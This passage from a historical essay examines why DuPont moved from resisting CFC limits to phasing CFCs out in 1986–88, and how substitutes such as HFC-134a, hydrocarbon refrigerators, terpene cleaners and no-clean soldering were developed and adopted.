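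DuPont had treated scientific uncertainty as a reason to wait in the 1970s, but now treated it as a reason to limit emissions. It gave two reasons for the change, neither of which depended on the ozone hole: CFC production was growing again, and the company no longer expected a few more years of research to settle the matter, which might take decades.

DuPont also said that the substitutes from its earlier research had never reached the market because "neither the market-place nor regulatory policy" had "provided the needed incentives". With those incentives, it believed, alternatives could be on sale in volume "in a time-frame of roughly five years", including the time needed for everything from toxicity tests to new equipment.

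This estimate helped the people who wanted strict limits. Opponents of regulation could previously argue that governments should wait until substitutes existed, but DuPont had now said that the substitutes depended on government action. Negotiators could also set a schedule around the estimate, which came from the largest producer, a company with no reason to make the task look easy. Five years from September 1986 was late 1991, well before the treaty's first actual cut in July 1993. Maxwell and Briscoe think the concession greatly strengthened the case for ending CFCs, and EPA and environmental groups went on to press for a complete phase-out within a decade.

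DuPont had not agreed to anything like that and wanted a transition of 20 to 30 years. That would have let most refrigerators and air conditioners wear out before their owners ran short of coolant, and given DuPont many more years of CFC sales. The five-year figure was an estimate of when substitutes might go on sale, with no promise that they would suit every use by then.

European producers suspected that DuPont had made a secret breakthrough. They eventually accepted the idea of a worldwide limit, but only one high enough to allow some further growth. Atochem opposed the treaty until the negotiations ended, according to Falkner, and Andersen and colleagues say ICI was obstructionist even after governments had signed. European aerosol companies were still saying they had no alternatives to CFCs, although their sprays sold in the United States had been free of CFCs since the American ban.

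### March 1988

The treaty signed in September 1987 suited DuPont fairly well because it set no date for ending CFCs and also bound DuPont's competitors. But within weeks the evidence against CFCs grew much stronger when research aircraft flying into the ozone hole found chlorine monoxide, which forms when chlorine reacts with ozone.

On 4 March 1988 Heckert wrote to a group of US senators that DuPont stood by its 1975 pledge, but that the evidence did not yet "point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions". He added that no available measure showed how much CFCs had contributed to any observed change in ozone. His wording was careful, because aircraft measurements had given strong evidence that chlorine was destroying ozone over Antarctica, but nobody had published an estimate of the damage elsewhere.

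The Ozone Trends Panel, an international group of scientists, did so later that month. It reviewed measurements from ground instruments and satellites and found that ozone in the northern hemisphere had already fallen by 1.7 to 3 per cent, and by up to 6 per cent in winter. Older models had forecast losses of this kind for the distant future. The measured losses were larger than predicted and occurred over latitudes where hundreds of millions of people live.

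McFarland had been the panel's only member from industry. As soon as the findings were public, he and Steed told the head of the Freon division that production would have to end almost completely for the stratosphere to recover. Senior managers accepted this in less than a week (Heckert remembered three days), and DuPont announced on 24 March, 20 days after Heckert's letter to the senators, that it would phase out CFCs.

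The following month, the Los Angeles Times' *Food Package Industry to Cut Ozone Threat* noted that DuPont had not said when it would stop making CFCs. Later that year, Glas wrote in *Du Pont's position on CFCs* that the company would stop by the turn of the century, and he urged governments to ratify the treaty quickly and begin reviewing its limits. DuPont would have about 12 years to make the transition, though it had wanted 20 or 30.

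The substitutes were not much closer than before. In September 1986 DuPont had said they would take roughly five years, and eighteen months later its officials told the *Los Angeles Times* ("Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry") that replacements for the main uses, chiefly refrigeration, were at least five years away. Steed was optimistic about HFC-134a but offered no guarantees. The company had recently tested a promising replacement for the solvent used in electronics and found it highly toxic to laboratory animals. Before the two-year test ended, the biologists warned DuPont not to count on the compound.

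DuPont's customers had more to fear from the announcement than its competitors did. An association of appliance makers said the change would not be such a problem if it could be sure of supplies, but its members had used CFCs in all 8.2 million refrigerators and freezers they made in the United States in 1987. Many had been DuPont's allies in the Alliance, and they worried about getting CFCs for equipment already in service. Lee Thomas, the head of EPA, welcomed the decision as an "unmistakable signal" that substitutes could soon be available. Mike Harris of ICI was less impressed, saying it had been clear for some time that CFCs would eventually disappear.

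### Why DuPont changed its position

Much of the evidence about DuPont's motives comes from people who worked there. Maxwell and Briscoe's account of the internal discussions rests largely on company documents and what DuPont officials told them. In the 1994 interview, Heckert gives his own version of events. Critics rely more on advertisements, letters and testimony, which are good evidence of what DuPont said in public but not of why it acted. Maxwell and Briscoe nevertheless conclude that DuPont was pursuing its economic interests, an explanation the company would not have chosen for itself.

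DuPont said that it had followed the science. According to Heckert, the company refused to act on speculation but did not hesitate once hard evidence appeared. Another official, Dwight Bedsole, told Congress that nobody discussed the financial effects of the decision during the week it was made. Glas told a newspaper that he had felt good about the decision and that his children had responded, "Dad, that's fantastic." *Making of the Ozone Hole* (Abbotts, 1990) contrasts Glas's story with the chemical industry's record as a whole.

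The timing in 1988 fits this explanation well. Nothing else that happened between 4 and 24 March easily explains the reversal, and DuPont acted before other scientists had checked the result. They confirmed it at a meeting in the Netherlands that October, according to *Additional Dates of Interest*, a timeline of the ozone issue.

Science explains the 1986 decision less well. Steed and McFarland produced a new analysis, but they used familiar models, and anyone could have asked in 1980 what would happen if production kept growing. By 1986, DuPont had also decided in principle that its future lay with substitutes, so Maxwell and Briscoe think the 1988 announcement sped up a change already under way. The managers may not have discussed money that week because they had considered it two years earlier.

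Fear of stricter rules in the United States alone better explains DuPont's shift in 1986. EPA officials were publicly arguing for an 85 per cent cut. Steed and Kevin Fay, the Alliance's director, believed that tough domestic regulation was inevitable unless industry acted first. In a statement that September, DuPont insisted that "only cooperative action among countries will be effective", and asked EPA to negotiate any American rules with producers and users and keep them consistent with international agreements. The next year the company told Congress there was "no immediate crisis that demands unilateral regulation".

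The threat of domestic controls was real. In May 1987, Bledsoe briefed White House colleagues in *Stratospheric Ozone Status* (1987) before a cabinet-level discussion, and the accompanying papers included the option of domestic controls "in lieu of or in addition to" a treaty. The pressure continued after the treaty was signed. The Christian Science Monitor's *Industry scrambles to find ozone-safe CFC substitutes* reported that a Senate committee was considering a bill in 1988 to phase out 95 per cent of CFCs by 1996.

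Rivalry with European producers also helps explain DuPont's shift. DuPont feared a ban in the United States partly because ICI and Atochem could have gone on selling CFCs everywhere else, as they had after 1978. Its support for the treaty depended on assurances from American officials that no provision would give the Europeans an advantage. European producers resisted the treaty for longer, even though they had access to the same research and the largest of them could also expect to profit from substitutes. Their governments, however, were not threatening them with strict national rules. This suggests that the threat of regulation at home explains much of the difference, although DuPont also had its own atmospheric scientists and had probably done more work on alternatives.

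A simpler theory is that DuPont wanted to sell more expensive chemicals. CFC-11 and CFC-12 were commodities that many companies could make and that earned little. The substitutes would be specialty chemicals, which would be harder to make and would sell in smaller quantities at higher prices, with few competitors. Glas said there was "a tremendous market potential" because $3 billion of CFCs were sold worldwide and regulation was about to eliminate 70 per cent of that. Maxwell and Briscoe think the prospect of higher profits was central to the decision.

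Profits from the substitutes were far from certain, though. Industry projected in 1989 that HCFCs and HFCs would take 40 per cent of the old CFC market. At that share, producers' revenue would double if the substitutes sold for five times the price of CFCs (0.4 × 5 = 2), but fall by a fifth if they sold for twice the price (0.4 × 2 = 0.8). The break-even price was two and a half times that of CFCs, before allowing for higher production costs and factories costing hundreds of millions of dollars. Electronics companies then moved away from CFC-113 without waiting for DuPont's replacement, depriving DuPont of the most profitable part of its remaining CFC business. Even in 1994, Heckert said it remained to be seen whether the company would be happy with the substitutes business in ten or twenty years.

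The hope of profit also fits DuPont's preferred schedule, a gradual phase-out, better than the sudden one it got. A gradual phase-out would have let the company keep selling CFCs while it built up the new business, instead of giving them up before it had an approved substitute to sell. Profit probably explains why DuPont could accept a worldwide limit at all, but it is a less convincing reason for the haste of March 1988, except that the company could see which way the rules were going. Malloy, a DuPont vice-president, argued that another producer would make an announcement if DuPont did not, and he wanted DuPont to get the credit.

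Some people have suggested that DuPont turned against CFCs because its patents were running out. Tolba of UNEP said in 1990 that the industry had supported the treaty because patents no longer protected CFCs and companies could market new, more profitable compounds. DuPont officials told Maxwell and Briscoe that patents had no influence on the decision. Their denial is not proof, but CFCs were more than fifty years old by 1986, so the basic patents had not expired recently. Sceptics of the ozone science went further and claimed that the producers had invented ozone depletion to sell substitutes, which makes little sense because DuPont had spent twelve years disputing it.

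Critics have a stronger case when they say that DuPont delayed action. INSEAD's *DuPont's Choice* (2026), a business-school teaching case, describes "nearly two decades of tergiversation" before the 1988 announcement. That overstates the length of a dispute that began in 1974, but DuPont did have a list of candidate substitutes by 1980, and it helped organise opposition to the rules that would have created a market for them. Its defenders can reply that forecasts of ozone loss were falling in the early 1980s, and that a company that gave up CFCs on its own would have lost its customers to other producers. The risk of losing customers was a good reason to continue production but a poor reason to lobby against a rule that would have bound all American producers, although such a rule would not have bound European ones.

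DuPont also kept resisting deadlines after it accepted the goal of a phase-out. In January 1990 it testified that ending CFCs by July 1996 would cause "severe economic and social disruption", according to the Cry Wolf Project, which collects industry predictions about the cost of regulation. The Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Accelerate CFC Phase-Out* (1991) reported that DuPont adopted 1996 as its own date in October 1991. DuPont attributed this to new findings that the ozone layer was thinning faster than expected. It had also planned to be making HFC-134a commercially by the end of 1990, so it expected to have a substitute to sell by the time it called for a faster phase-out.

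## Refrigerators and car air conditioners

HFC-134a, which DuPont planned to be making by the end of 1990, was meant for refrigerators and car air conditioners. A household refrigerator's sealed circuit loses little coolant and needs little servicing. In a car, the engine drives the compressor, so coolant leaks past the seal on the turning shaft and through rubber hoses, and a mechanic has to top it up. Topping up American cars took about 42,000 tonnes of CFC-12 in 1986, according to an Allied-Signal speaker at UNEP's meeting in The Hague.

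### A compound first noted in 1929

The General Motors team that developed CFCs listed HFC-134a as a promising coolant in 1929 but shelved it because CFC-12 was cheaper to make. This account comes from *Industry Leadership in Motor Vehicle Air Conditioning (MACs)* (Andersen, Baker and colleagues, 2025), a history by people who worked on later changes of coolant. ICI came across the compound again in a search for alternatives that it began as a precaution in 1974–75, and by 1980 it had narrowed the list to HFC-134a and HCFC-123. Both were harder and more expensive to make than CFCs, and customers were not interested, so ICI did not pay for toxicity tests, as its managers later told Araujo and Harrison (*Technological Trajectories and Path Dependence*). When ICI reopened the work in March 1986, 57 years after the General Motors team had listed HFC-134a, nobody had brought the compound near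 the market.

HFC-134a suited refrigerators and car air conditioners because it behaves much like CFC-12. It boils at about −26 °C and CFC-12 at about −30 °C, so the two work at similar pressures. Unlike HFC-152a, it is not flammable. It contains no chlorine, but it is a strong greenhouse gas.

HFC-134a (CF₃CH₂F) is harder to make than CFC-12 (CCl₂F₂). A molecule of CFC-12 has one carbon atom and two fluorine atoms. HFC-134a has two carbons and four fluorines, and three of the fluorines must be on one carbon and the fourth on the other. A molecule with two on each is a different compound, HFC-134, whose toxicity was unknown. In October 1988 DuPont was still comparing many possible ways to make HFC-134a and expected that work to continue through 1990.

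### How competitors shared the tests

By January 1988, producers had set up a joint testing scheme, the Program for Alternative Fluorocarbon Toxicity Testing (PAFT). A companion scheme, the Alternative Fluorocarbons Environmental Acceptability Study (AFEAS), paid for research on what the new chemicals would do in the atmosphere and to living things.

The companies cooperated only partly to save money. Derelanko's *Toxicity Testing of Alternatives* gives the view of a toxicologist at Allied-Signal, one of the members. Companies normally leave the long, expensive tests until they know a product has a future, but the coming limits on CFCs forced them to start before anyone was making the chemicals in quantity. Producing enough of a compound to test sometimes cost more than the tests. Few laboratories could run long inhalation studies, and several candidates would have needed them at the same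 time. Countries also required different tests, so companies working separately would have repeated a good deal of each other's testing.

The toxicologists began with quick, inexpensive tests that could rule out a compound, including tests for genetic damage and for irregular heartbeats in dogs. They then exposed rats to the remaining compounds for four weeks, for thirteen weeks and finally for most of the animals' lives.

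Sharing the results was difficult because each company's manufacturing process left different impurities, which might themselves be toxic, and a list of those impurities could reveal the process. The companies therefore sent their lists to an independent accounting firm, which combined them and gave the toxicologists a single list with the highest level of each impurity. The toxicologists could then set purity limits without knowing which company used which process.

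Derelanko put the cost at $3 million to $5 million per compound. Split evenly among the 15 companies then taking part, that was at most about $330,000 each per compound, which is little compared with the cost of a factory. The larger benefit was time, because the programme's organisers thought they could finish in five years what would normally take six or seven, or more.

None of the early results ruled out a candidate for its intended use, although HCFC-123 needed a stricter workplace limit than CFC-11. HFC-134a had very low toxicity. DuPont had expected the final results for the leading candidates in 1992 or 1993. The programme grew to cover several more compounds and was virtually complete by late 1995, according to *Industry's cooperative effort to test the health and safety*.

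### Plants and the car makers' pledge

The companies that were testing the substitutes together also competed hard to manufacture them. A DuPont spokeswoman told The Christian Science Monitor in August 1988 that this was "a very hot competitive race". Falkner finds that the negotiators never seriously considered setting up public research programmes to find substitutes, so the timetable depended on what a few firms decided to build.

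In September 1988 DuPont announced a plant costing more than $25 million to make HFC-134a in million-pound (about 450-tonne) quantities by 1990, two years earlier than it had planned. The company called this a significant financial risk, because results from toxicity screening and customers' trials would arrive only just before the plant started up. The lifetime tests would take longer.

ICI took a similar gamble, though it had very little business in the United States or in air conditioning. Early in 1988 it learned that American car makers wanted a replacement by 1992 and were fairly sure that it should be HFC-134a. One manager remembered customers asking for large quantities of "a product that currently existed in a test tube". ICI began building its first plant while its chemists were still developing the process, and between 1988 and 1993 it invested in three plants, in Britain, the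 United States and Japan.

The car makers' statements mattered because they had alternatives to HFC-134a. HCFC-22 was already on sale, and engineers from General Electric and Sanden, a maker of car air conditioners, had tested a sealed electric system that they thought could run on it. The system needed up to 60 per cent more power than an ordinary one until the engineers reduced the heat entering the car and improved the condenser. A chemical company that built a plant for HFC-134a therefore risked finding that its largest customers had chosen another coolant. Car makers, in turn, risked redesigning their air conditioners for a coolant that chemical companies might never make in quantity.

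The car makers dealt with this by announcing jointly that they would adopt HFC-134a as soon as it was available, although regulators had not finished approving it and no one was producing it commercially. Andersen and colleagues say in their 2018 history that this gave the chemical companies the confidence to invest long before the treaty would have required it. Stephen Andersen was an EPA official who worked closely with the car industry, and he may be generous to a project he was part of. But the ICI managers, who were on the sellers' side, also describe the car makers' demand as a reason to hurry.

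The pledge mainly reduced the risk that HFC-134a would pass its tests and still find no buyers. Other risks remained, because the pledge did not commit the car makers to buying a fixed quantity, and a bad toxicity result would have made it worthless. DuPont had decided in March 1988, for other reasons, to give up CFCs, so the car makers probably affected how fast and how much it invested more than whether it invested.

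### Forecasts and results

According to Falkner, the trade press in 1988 did not expect commercial production of HFC-134a before 1993. That forecast was out of date by October 1988, when a DuPont manager at The Hague gave 1990 as the target. In 1989 DuPont announced production for the end of 1990 and expected to beat ICI by several months.

ICI seems to have been the first company to produce HFC-134a commercially. It launched its development programme in 1987, according to *Meeting the Challenge* (Lee-Mortimer, 1994), and commissioned its plant at Runcorn in north-west England in October 1990, three months ahead of schedule. A minister described the plant to the British Parliament as the world's first commercial plant for HFC-134a (Hansard, 1991). DuPont introduced its first HFC coolants under the Suva brand in 1991, according to ACHR News' *Still Developing Environmentally Safer Refrigerants*.

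An opening date says little about how much of the chemical customers could buy. The producers' own figures, in AFEAS's *HFC-134a Production and release data*, show how slowly output grew at first:

| Year | HFC-134a produced by reporting companies (tonnes) |
|---|---|
| 1990 | 200 |
| 1991 | 2,200 |
| 1992 | 6,400 |
| 1993 | 26,500 |
| 1994 | 50,400 |
| 1995 | 73,800 |

Topping up American cars took 42,000 tonnes of CFC-12 in 1986. Output of the substitute in 1990 was about half of 1 per cent of that amount, and did not exceed it until 1994. The forecast date of 1993 was therefore three years too late for the first plant but about right for large-scale supply. In September 1986 DuPont had estimated that substitutes could be on sale in volume in roughly five years, which was a year or two optimistic. The substitute was still available in quantity before the ban on new CFCs took effect in developed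 countries in January 1996.

New cars began to use HFC-134a in 1990, according to Andersen, Baker and colleagues. If the toxicity programme kept to its schedule, the first of these cars were on the road two or three years before its final results. The change took more than a decade, and the last new cars with CFC-12 date from 2003. Tata Motors in India switched its cars and light trucks in the mid-1990s, although the treaty gave developing countries until 2010.

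Refrigerators switched later. At The Hague, Kuijpers of Philips thought HFC-134a was unlikely to be in full use in small refrigeration until 1994 or 1995, and Falkner dates the industry's move to HFCs to the mid-1990s. The cooling industry's use of ozone-depleting chemicals had kept rising, from about 420,000 tonnes in 1985 to more than 480,000 in 1990, while other industries cut theirs.

The price turned out to be manageable. Andersen, Baker and colleagues found that the new coolant added about $5 to the cost of a car, and that the equipment cost no more once factories were making it at scale. This agrees fairly well with the forecasts. EPA's experts had expected the coolant to cost three to five times as much as CFCs, or between $2.60 and $7 extra per kilogram, and a car holds very roughly a kilogram.

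The producers benefited less. They had all built plants at about the same time, and the resulting overcapacity pushed the price of HFC-134a below what ICI had forecast. ICI had also decided in 1989 not to invest in any new HCFCs, because it expected governments to restrict them as quickly as they had restricted CFCs. Governments restricted HCFCs more slowly, and many customers bought them in the meantime. Managers told Araujo and Harrison that ICI had missed enormous opportunities by moving too early.

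### Oil, seals and electricity

HFC-134a could not simply replace CFC-12, because it did not work with the mineral oil in existing compressors. Some of a compressor's oil always travels round the circuit with the refrigerant. Mineral oil dissolves in CFC-12 and returns to the compressor with it, but it hardly mixes with HFC-134a, so it can collect in the cold part of the circuit and leave the compressor short of lubrication.

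Chemists therefore had to develop synthetic oils along with the coolant. Refrigerator makers adopted polyolester oils, and the United Nations Industrial Development Organization was still teaching people how to handle them in its *HFC-134a Training Workshop for Domestic Refrigeration* (1996). In 1993, General Motors gave James Baker, a co-author of the 2025 history, an award for developing the lubricants that let its vehicles use HFC-134a. Seals and hoses also had to withstand the new mixture of coolant and oil for years, and car makers and service associations tested materials and lubricants together.

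DuPont had predicted at The Hague that these trials, rather than the toxicity tests, would determine how quickly the substitutes were adopted. It expected customers to need at least three to five years after commercial production began to convert their factories and bring in the new chemicals. Three to five years from late 1990 is 1993 to 1995, when most of the growth in output came.

Refrigerator makers also had to meet new American limits on electricity use, and early tests showed that HFC-134a made small refrigerators 5 to 6 per cent less efficient. Their trade association said in 1988 that manufacturers would have to redesign about 59 per cent of that year's models to meet the 1990 standard. They had planned to do this with better insulation, but the best insulation was foam blown with CFC-11. Foam blown with HCFC-123, one possible replacement, insulated 10 to 15 per cent less well. Companies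 also had a good reason to wait, because they might have to redesign a refrigerator twice, first for a temporary coolant and then for a permanent one.

Andersen, Baker and colleagues judge HFC-134a about as efficient as CFC-12 in car air conditioners, so engineers seem to have made up most of any efficiency loss.

### Machines already in use

HFC-134a could not directly replace CFCs in most existing machines because it needed a different oil, although the Los Angeles Times had reported in March 1988 that it could do so in many products. To convert an old car, a mechanic had to remove the CFC-12, add a compatible oil and sometimes replace seals or other parts. An official of the American air-conditioning industry warned that a complete phase-out would leave equipment already in use "high and dry".

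Akzo, a Dutch chemical company, offered a blend of CFC-12 with about 13 per cent dimethyl ether that worked in existing machines without redesign. Akzo said that the blend reduced the potential for ozone depletion by over 20 per cent. But it needed a separate recycling system from pure CFC-12, and without one, mechanics would probably let it escape during repairs. Kuijpers used this as an example of how one way of reducing CFC use could interfere with another.

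The main solution was to stop wasting existing CFC-12. In 1988 Americans recycled less than 1 per cent of their CFC-11 and CFC-12 coolant. Coolant was so cheap that mechanics vented what was left in a car's air conditioner before refilling it. In January that year EPA, car makers, repairers, a product-testing laboratory and several environmental groups began a joint project to develop machines that could recover and clean CFC-12 in an ordinary garage. Within about a year they had working equipment, and car makers had accepted recycled coolant for repairs under warranty. The car makers then placed bulk orders for the machines and required their dealers to use them. Sales passed $2 billion within a year, according to Andersen and colleagues.

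American law later allowed only trained technicians to buy CFC-12 and ended its sale in the small cans that people used to refill their own car air conditioners. William Kume of General Motors found that recovery machines meeting the official specification left some coolant behind. According to Andersen, Baker and colleagues, the EPA was unwilling to admit the failure, so SAE, the engineers' society, wrote a new standard that required a stronger vacuum and a longer recovery time.

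Their history also claims that recycling kept "hundreds of millions of tons" of CFC-12 out of the air. That figure cannot be right, because topping up American cars at the 1986 rate would have taken more than 2,000 years to use even 100 million tonnes. The real saving was smaller, but it probably still mattered to owners of older cars once production had stopped.

Other countries moved at different speeds. In Germany, Hoechst set up a recycling system for CFC coolants soon after the treaty. ICI launched a British network for household refrigerators in March 1990, according to Hansard (1990). Japan passed its law on recovering CFCs from car air conditioners only in 2001, and JAMA (2001), the Japanese car makers' association, welcomed it. Insulation was harder to deal with than coolant. In 1988, experts thought 30 to 50 per cent of the CFC-11 in a refrigerator's foam might be recoverable, but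 the methods were still being developed, and it seemed burning the foam might be cheaper.

### The hydrocarbon refrigerator

Propane and butane were alternatives to HFC-134a for replacing CFCs in refrigerators. These flammable hydrocarbons, which had already replaced CFCs in many sprays, are also good coolants, and a household refrigerator needs very little of them. Speakers at The Hague in 1988 said that engineers were discussing them for this reason, and Kuijpers thought that some flammable coolants might save electricity. The large chemical companies did not offer a hydrocarbon refrigerant to replace CFC-12. They were investing in fluorocarbons that only a few firms could make, and had little to gain from a coolant that any gas supplier could sell.

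Greenpeace took up the idea in Germany in late 1991. In June 1992 it reached an agreement with DKK Scharfenstein, a nearly bankrupt East German manufacturer, to build ten refrigerators without CFCs, and then helped to market the technology under the name Greenfreeze. The main German manufacturers campaigned against the technology at first, but adopted it when the campaign damaged their reputation and customers began to switch. By 1996 hydrocarbon refrigerators had 90 per cent of the German household market. Hoechst, which had been counting on sales of HFCs, lost much of its home market for refrigerator coolant.

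Refrigerator makers had blamed their slow progress on technical barriers, chiefly the lack of a drop-in substitute. Falkner thinks their close ties with chemical companies also mattered, because the refrigerator makers waited for these suppliers to solve the problem. The German case supports him. Manufacturers that had rejected hydrocarbons switched almost the entire German market to them in about four years, once a competitor was ready to sell hydrocarbon refrigerators. The treaty had made the end of CFC-12 certain, but it did not ensure that anyone would develop the best replacement. A campaign group and a failing factory did more to develop it than the companies with research budgets.

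Hydrocarbons had less success elsewhere. Switzerland and the Nordic countries adopted them, but American safety rules effectively kept them out of household refrigerators. American manufacturers had already chosen HFC-134a for the coolant and HCFCs for the foam, and they resisted switching. Large commercial refrigeration, a much bigger market, also stayed mostly with HCFCs and HFCs.

Flammability was a more serious objection in a car, which needs more coolant than a household refrigerator and has part of the cooling circuit inside the cabin. Engineers judged propane far too flammable for an ordinary car air conditioner. Newer designs keep the propane outside the cabin and use a separate liquid to cool the cabin air. In November 2024 Ford, on behalf of many car makers, asked EPA to approve propane for such systems in electric cars.

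## Electronics cleaning and foam packaging

American refrigerator makers mostly waited for their chemical suppliers to find a replacement for CFC-12. Large electronics companies depended on CFC-113, which looked harder to replace, but many stopped using it before those suppliers had a lasting substitute to sell.

### What CFC-113 did

Before soldering components to a circuit board, manufacturers coat the metal with flux, often made from rosin, a pine resin. The flux cleans the metal and helps carry heat to the joint, but it leaves a residue that can trap harmful salts and stop protective coatings from sticking. A stray speck can also cause faulty signals. That might not matter in a transistor radio, but a manager quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *How Orange Rinds Help Save the Ozone* said it could be disastrous in a space probe's guidance system.

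Lea (1988), in *Restrictions on the Use of Chlorofluorocarbons for Cleaning Soldered PCBs*, reported that manufacturers used CFC-113 to clean almost all soldered boards. The solvent did not burn, had low toxicity and left little or no residue when it evaporated. Its low surface tension helped it seep into narrow gaps. Cleaning machines could distil and reuse the solvent, but nearly all of it eventually escaped. EPA's *The U.S. Solvent Cleaning Industry and the Transition to Non-Ozone-Depleting Substances* (2004) assumes that annual emissions equalled 90 per cent of the new solvent companies bought.

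EPA estimated that American electronics companies used 94.7 million pounds (about 43,000 tonnes) of CFC-113 in 1986. IPC's *Cleaning and Cleanliness Test Program Phase 1 Test Results* (1989), from the circuit-board industry's trade association, implies only about 52 million pounds. IPC counted only CFC-113 used to clean circuit assemblies, which probably explains much of the difference.

Electronics companies at first argued that CFC-113 was essential and hoped for a slow phase-out. Chemical producers agreed that it would be harder to replace than CFC-11 or CFC-12, and one promising DuPont candidate had already proved toxic in animal tests. In February 1988 DuPont introduced Freon SMT, an interim cleaner with an ozone depletion potential 25 per cent lower, but that October it was still looking for a long-term replacement. The US military, the world's largest buyer of electronics, also required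 its suppliers to use CFC solvents, according to Falkner. Suppliers could not use a better method on those orders until the military changed its rules.

### Terpenes, water and no-clean soldering

In January 1988 the American telephone company AT&T told a conference in Washington that it had a cleaning method as effective as CFC-113. It had been working on the problem with Petroferm, a small research company in Florida, since about 1983. The research therefore began before the treaty, though the treaty made the result much easier to sell.

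Petroferm's BioAct EC-7 contained terpenes, oily compounds found in citrus rind and pine bark. The terpenes dissolved the flux residue, and water then rinsed both away before the board was dried. Unlike CFC-113, EC-7 could burn, but its flash point was high enough to count as "combustible" rather than "flammable". Petroferm's chairman made that point in a letter to the Los Angeles Times, *Ozone Loss*, and said that AT&T would convert 25 to 33 per cent of its CFC use to EC-7 within two years.

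Petroferm also said that EC-7 cleaned better than CFCs. *Terpene vs. CFC Defluxing in Hybrid Circuits Manufacturing* (Osvalder, 1990) partly supports this, finding that EC-7 cleaned as well as CFC-113 and in some cases better. According to EPA, this kind of cleaning showed that companies could clean boards with surface-mounted components without ozone-depleting solvents. But the equipment was complex and expensive, and many American companies later chose simpler methods.

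One alternative to CFC solvents was washing with water and a mild detergent. Heat and strong sprays partly make up for the lack of solvent, and blowers dry the board. Water and detergent are cheap, but the machines take up more floor space, drying uses energy, and the factory may have to treat its waste water. Water also works less well on parts with complicated shapes.

"No-clean" soldering avoids the wash. Solids make up 10 to 40 per cent of the flux in a traditional solder paste, but only 2 to 5 per cent in a no-clean paste. Some residue remains and may be visible, but many companies found in tests that it did not damage the connections. Soldering in nitrogen helps because hot metal oxidises less there, leaving less oxide for the flux to remove.

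According to Andersen and colleagues, Ford engineers in São Paulo helped inspire no-clean flux by making a flux from local plants that was less corrosive after heating than the usual pine-based kind. Switching took testing and staff training, and some boards still needed cleaning. But EPA cites one conversion that cost $25,000 and saved $100,000 to $200,000 a year, paying for itself within three months. IBM reported that no-clean flux cut its assembly costs by 10 per cent.

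### Why the users did not wait

Falkner gives three reasons why electronics companies acted on their own. Cleaning solvent was a small part of the finished product's cost and did not remain in it, so a company could change the process without redesigning its products. The industry also had no close ties to the chemical producers and was used to changing its technology quickly.

There was also little to gain from waiting, because DuPont could not say what the long-term replacement would be. There was public pressure too. In 1987 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, used EPA data to name the country's largest CFC emitters, including AT&T, IBM and the US Air Force.

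Northern Telecom, a Canadian telephone equipment maker later known as Nortel, used about a million kilograms of CFC-113 a year. At the UNEP meeting in The Hague in October 1988, it promised to halve its CFC use in three years and to end it as soon as possible. While it reduced leaks and waste, it worked on several alternatives: low-solids flux, water, terpenes and other solvents. In January 1992 it announced that it had stopped using CFC solvents at all 42 of its facilities, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Companies Can Meet Quicker Deadline for Protecting Ozone*.

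Circuit World's *Industry News* (1993) describes Northern Telecom as the first large electronics company to meet a public pledge to eliminate CFC-113, nine years ahead of the treaty. The nine years are relative to the London deadline of 2000; relative to the Copenhagen deadline of 1996, the lead is about four years. A company representative said in EHS Today's *Tapping Into EHS Value* that the company had spent $1 million on research and saved about $4 million over three years by buying less solvent, running fewer cleaning machines and disposing of less waste.

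Other companies set their own phase-out dates. The table compares the targets in *Conservation and Recycling Practices for CFC-113 and Methyl Chloroform* (Thome, Allen and colleagues, 1991) with the completed phase-outs listed in the October 1994 revision of *Alternatives for CFC-113 and Methyl Chloroform in Metal Cleaning* (Groshart, Bohnert and colleagues, 1991).

| Company | Target for ending CFC-113, as of June 1991 | Listed as finished by October 1994 |
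|---|---|---|
| Northern Telecom | 1991 | Yes |
| Motorola | 1992 | Yes |
| Intel | 1992 | No |
| IBM | 1993 | Yes |
| Hitachi | 1993 | Yes |
| AT&T | 1994 | Yes |
| Canon | 1994 | Yes |
| Matsushita | 1995 | Yes |
| Digital Equipment | 1995 | No |
| Honeywell | 1997 | No |

The 1994 list covers all ozone-depleting solvents. Intel may therefore have met its target for CFC-113 and still been using methyl chloroform.

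The pledges took several years to show up in national figures. American electronics companies used 59.1 million pounds of CFC-113 in 1991, still more than 60 per cent of the 1986 level, but only 6.6 million pounds in 1993. Government action probably contributed to the fall. The US tax on CFC-113 was $1.10 a pound in 1991, and companies already knew it would rise sharply by 1993. In February 1992 President Bush said he would order producers to stop making CFCs by the end of 1995. Some electronics manufacturing had also moved abroad, but that cannot explain the whole fall, because world consumption of CFC-113 dropped from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 in 1992.

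Smaller companies found the change harder. An official of the American Electronics Association said in 1992 that most big circuit-board producers could manage an earlier deadline, but that some small ones might have trouble paying for new equipment.

### ICOLP and the military specifications

EPA, AT&T and Northern Telecom set up the Industry Cooperative for Ozone Layer Protection (ICOLP) to speed up the replacement of CFC-113. By June 1991 its members included IBM, Motorola, Hitachi, Toshiba and Boeing, and its affiliates included the US Air Force and a Soviet chemistry institute. ICOLP and EPA published manuals on water-based cleaning, no-clean soldering, metal cleaning and other methods. Engineers from member companies wrote much of the material and included case studies from their own factories.

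The chemical producers had shared toxicity tests but kept their manufacturing processes secret from one another. Electronics companies could be open about their cleaning methods because they competed to sell telephones and computers, and a rival that learned to clean its circuit boards without CFCs gained little advantage over them.

ICOLP's members also tried to influence their suppliers. In Thailand they found that multinational companies, including their own, used 80 to 90 per cent of the ozone-depleting solvent to make export goods. They organised a pledge by multinationals to stop using these solvents abroad within a year of stopping at home.

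In the United States, a new law required warning labels on products made with CFCs. Electronics companies said they could not trace every component, and EPA quietly agreed not to apply the rule to them if they cleaned up their supply chains. The companies then told suppliers they would buy only parts certified as made without ozone-depleting chemicals, and offered to help pay for the change. This account comes from Andersen and colleagues, and Andersen helped run EPA's side of these partnerships. It does not address whether the public would have accepted a quiet exemption from a disclosure law.

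Changing the military specifications required a way to judge the alternatives. A rule that names a solvent is easy to check but excludes every other cleaning method. Manufacturers can choose their own method if the rule instead sets how clean the board must be, provided that everyone agrees on how to measure cleanliness. Northern Telecom told the Hague meeting that it was contributing to a joint government and business project, known as China Lake, to set reference standards for cleaning circuit boards. IPC published the first results of its own test programme in October 1989.

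The Defense Department also funded tests of no-clean flux, according to *Technical Issues and No-Clean Approaches*. Stephen Andersen of EPA co-chaired the department's committee for approving alternatives in electronics and aerospace, and his history describes a "wholesale abandonment" of military specifications that required ozone-depleting chemicals. The treaty did not require the military to change these specifications, but without the change some suppliers would have had a working replacement they were not allowed to use.

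### What the producers lost

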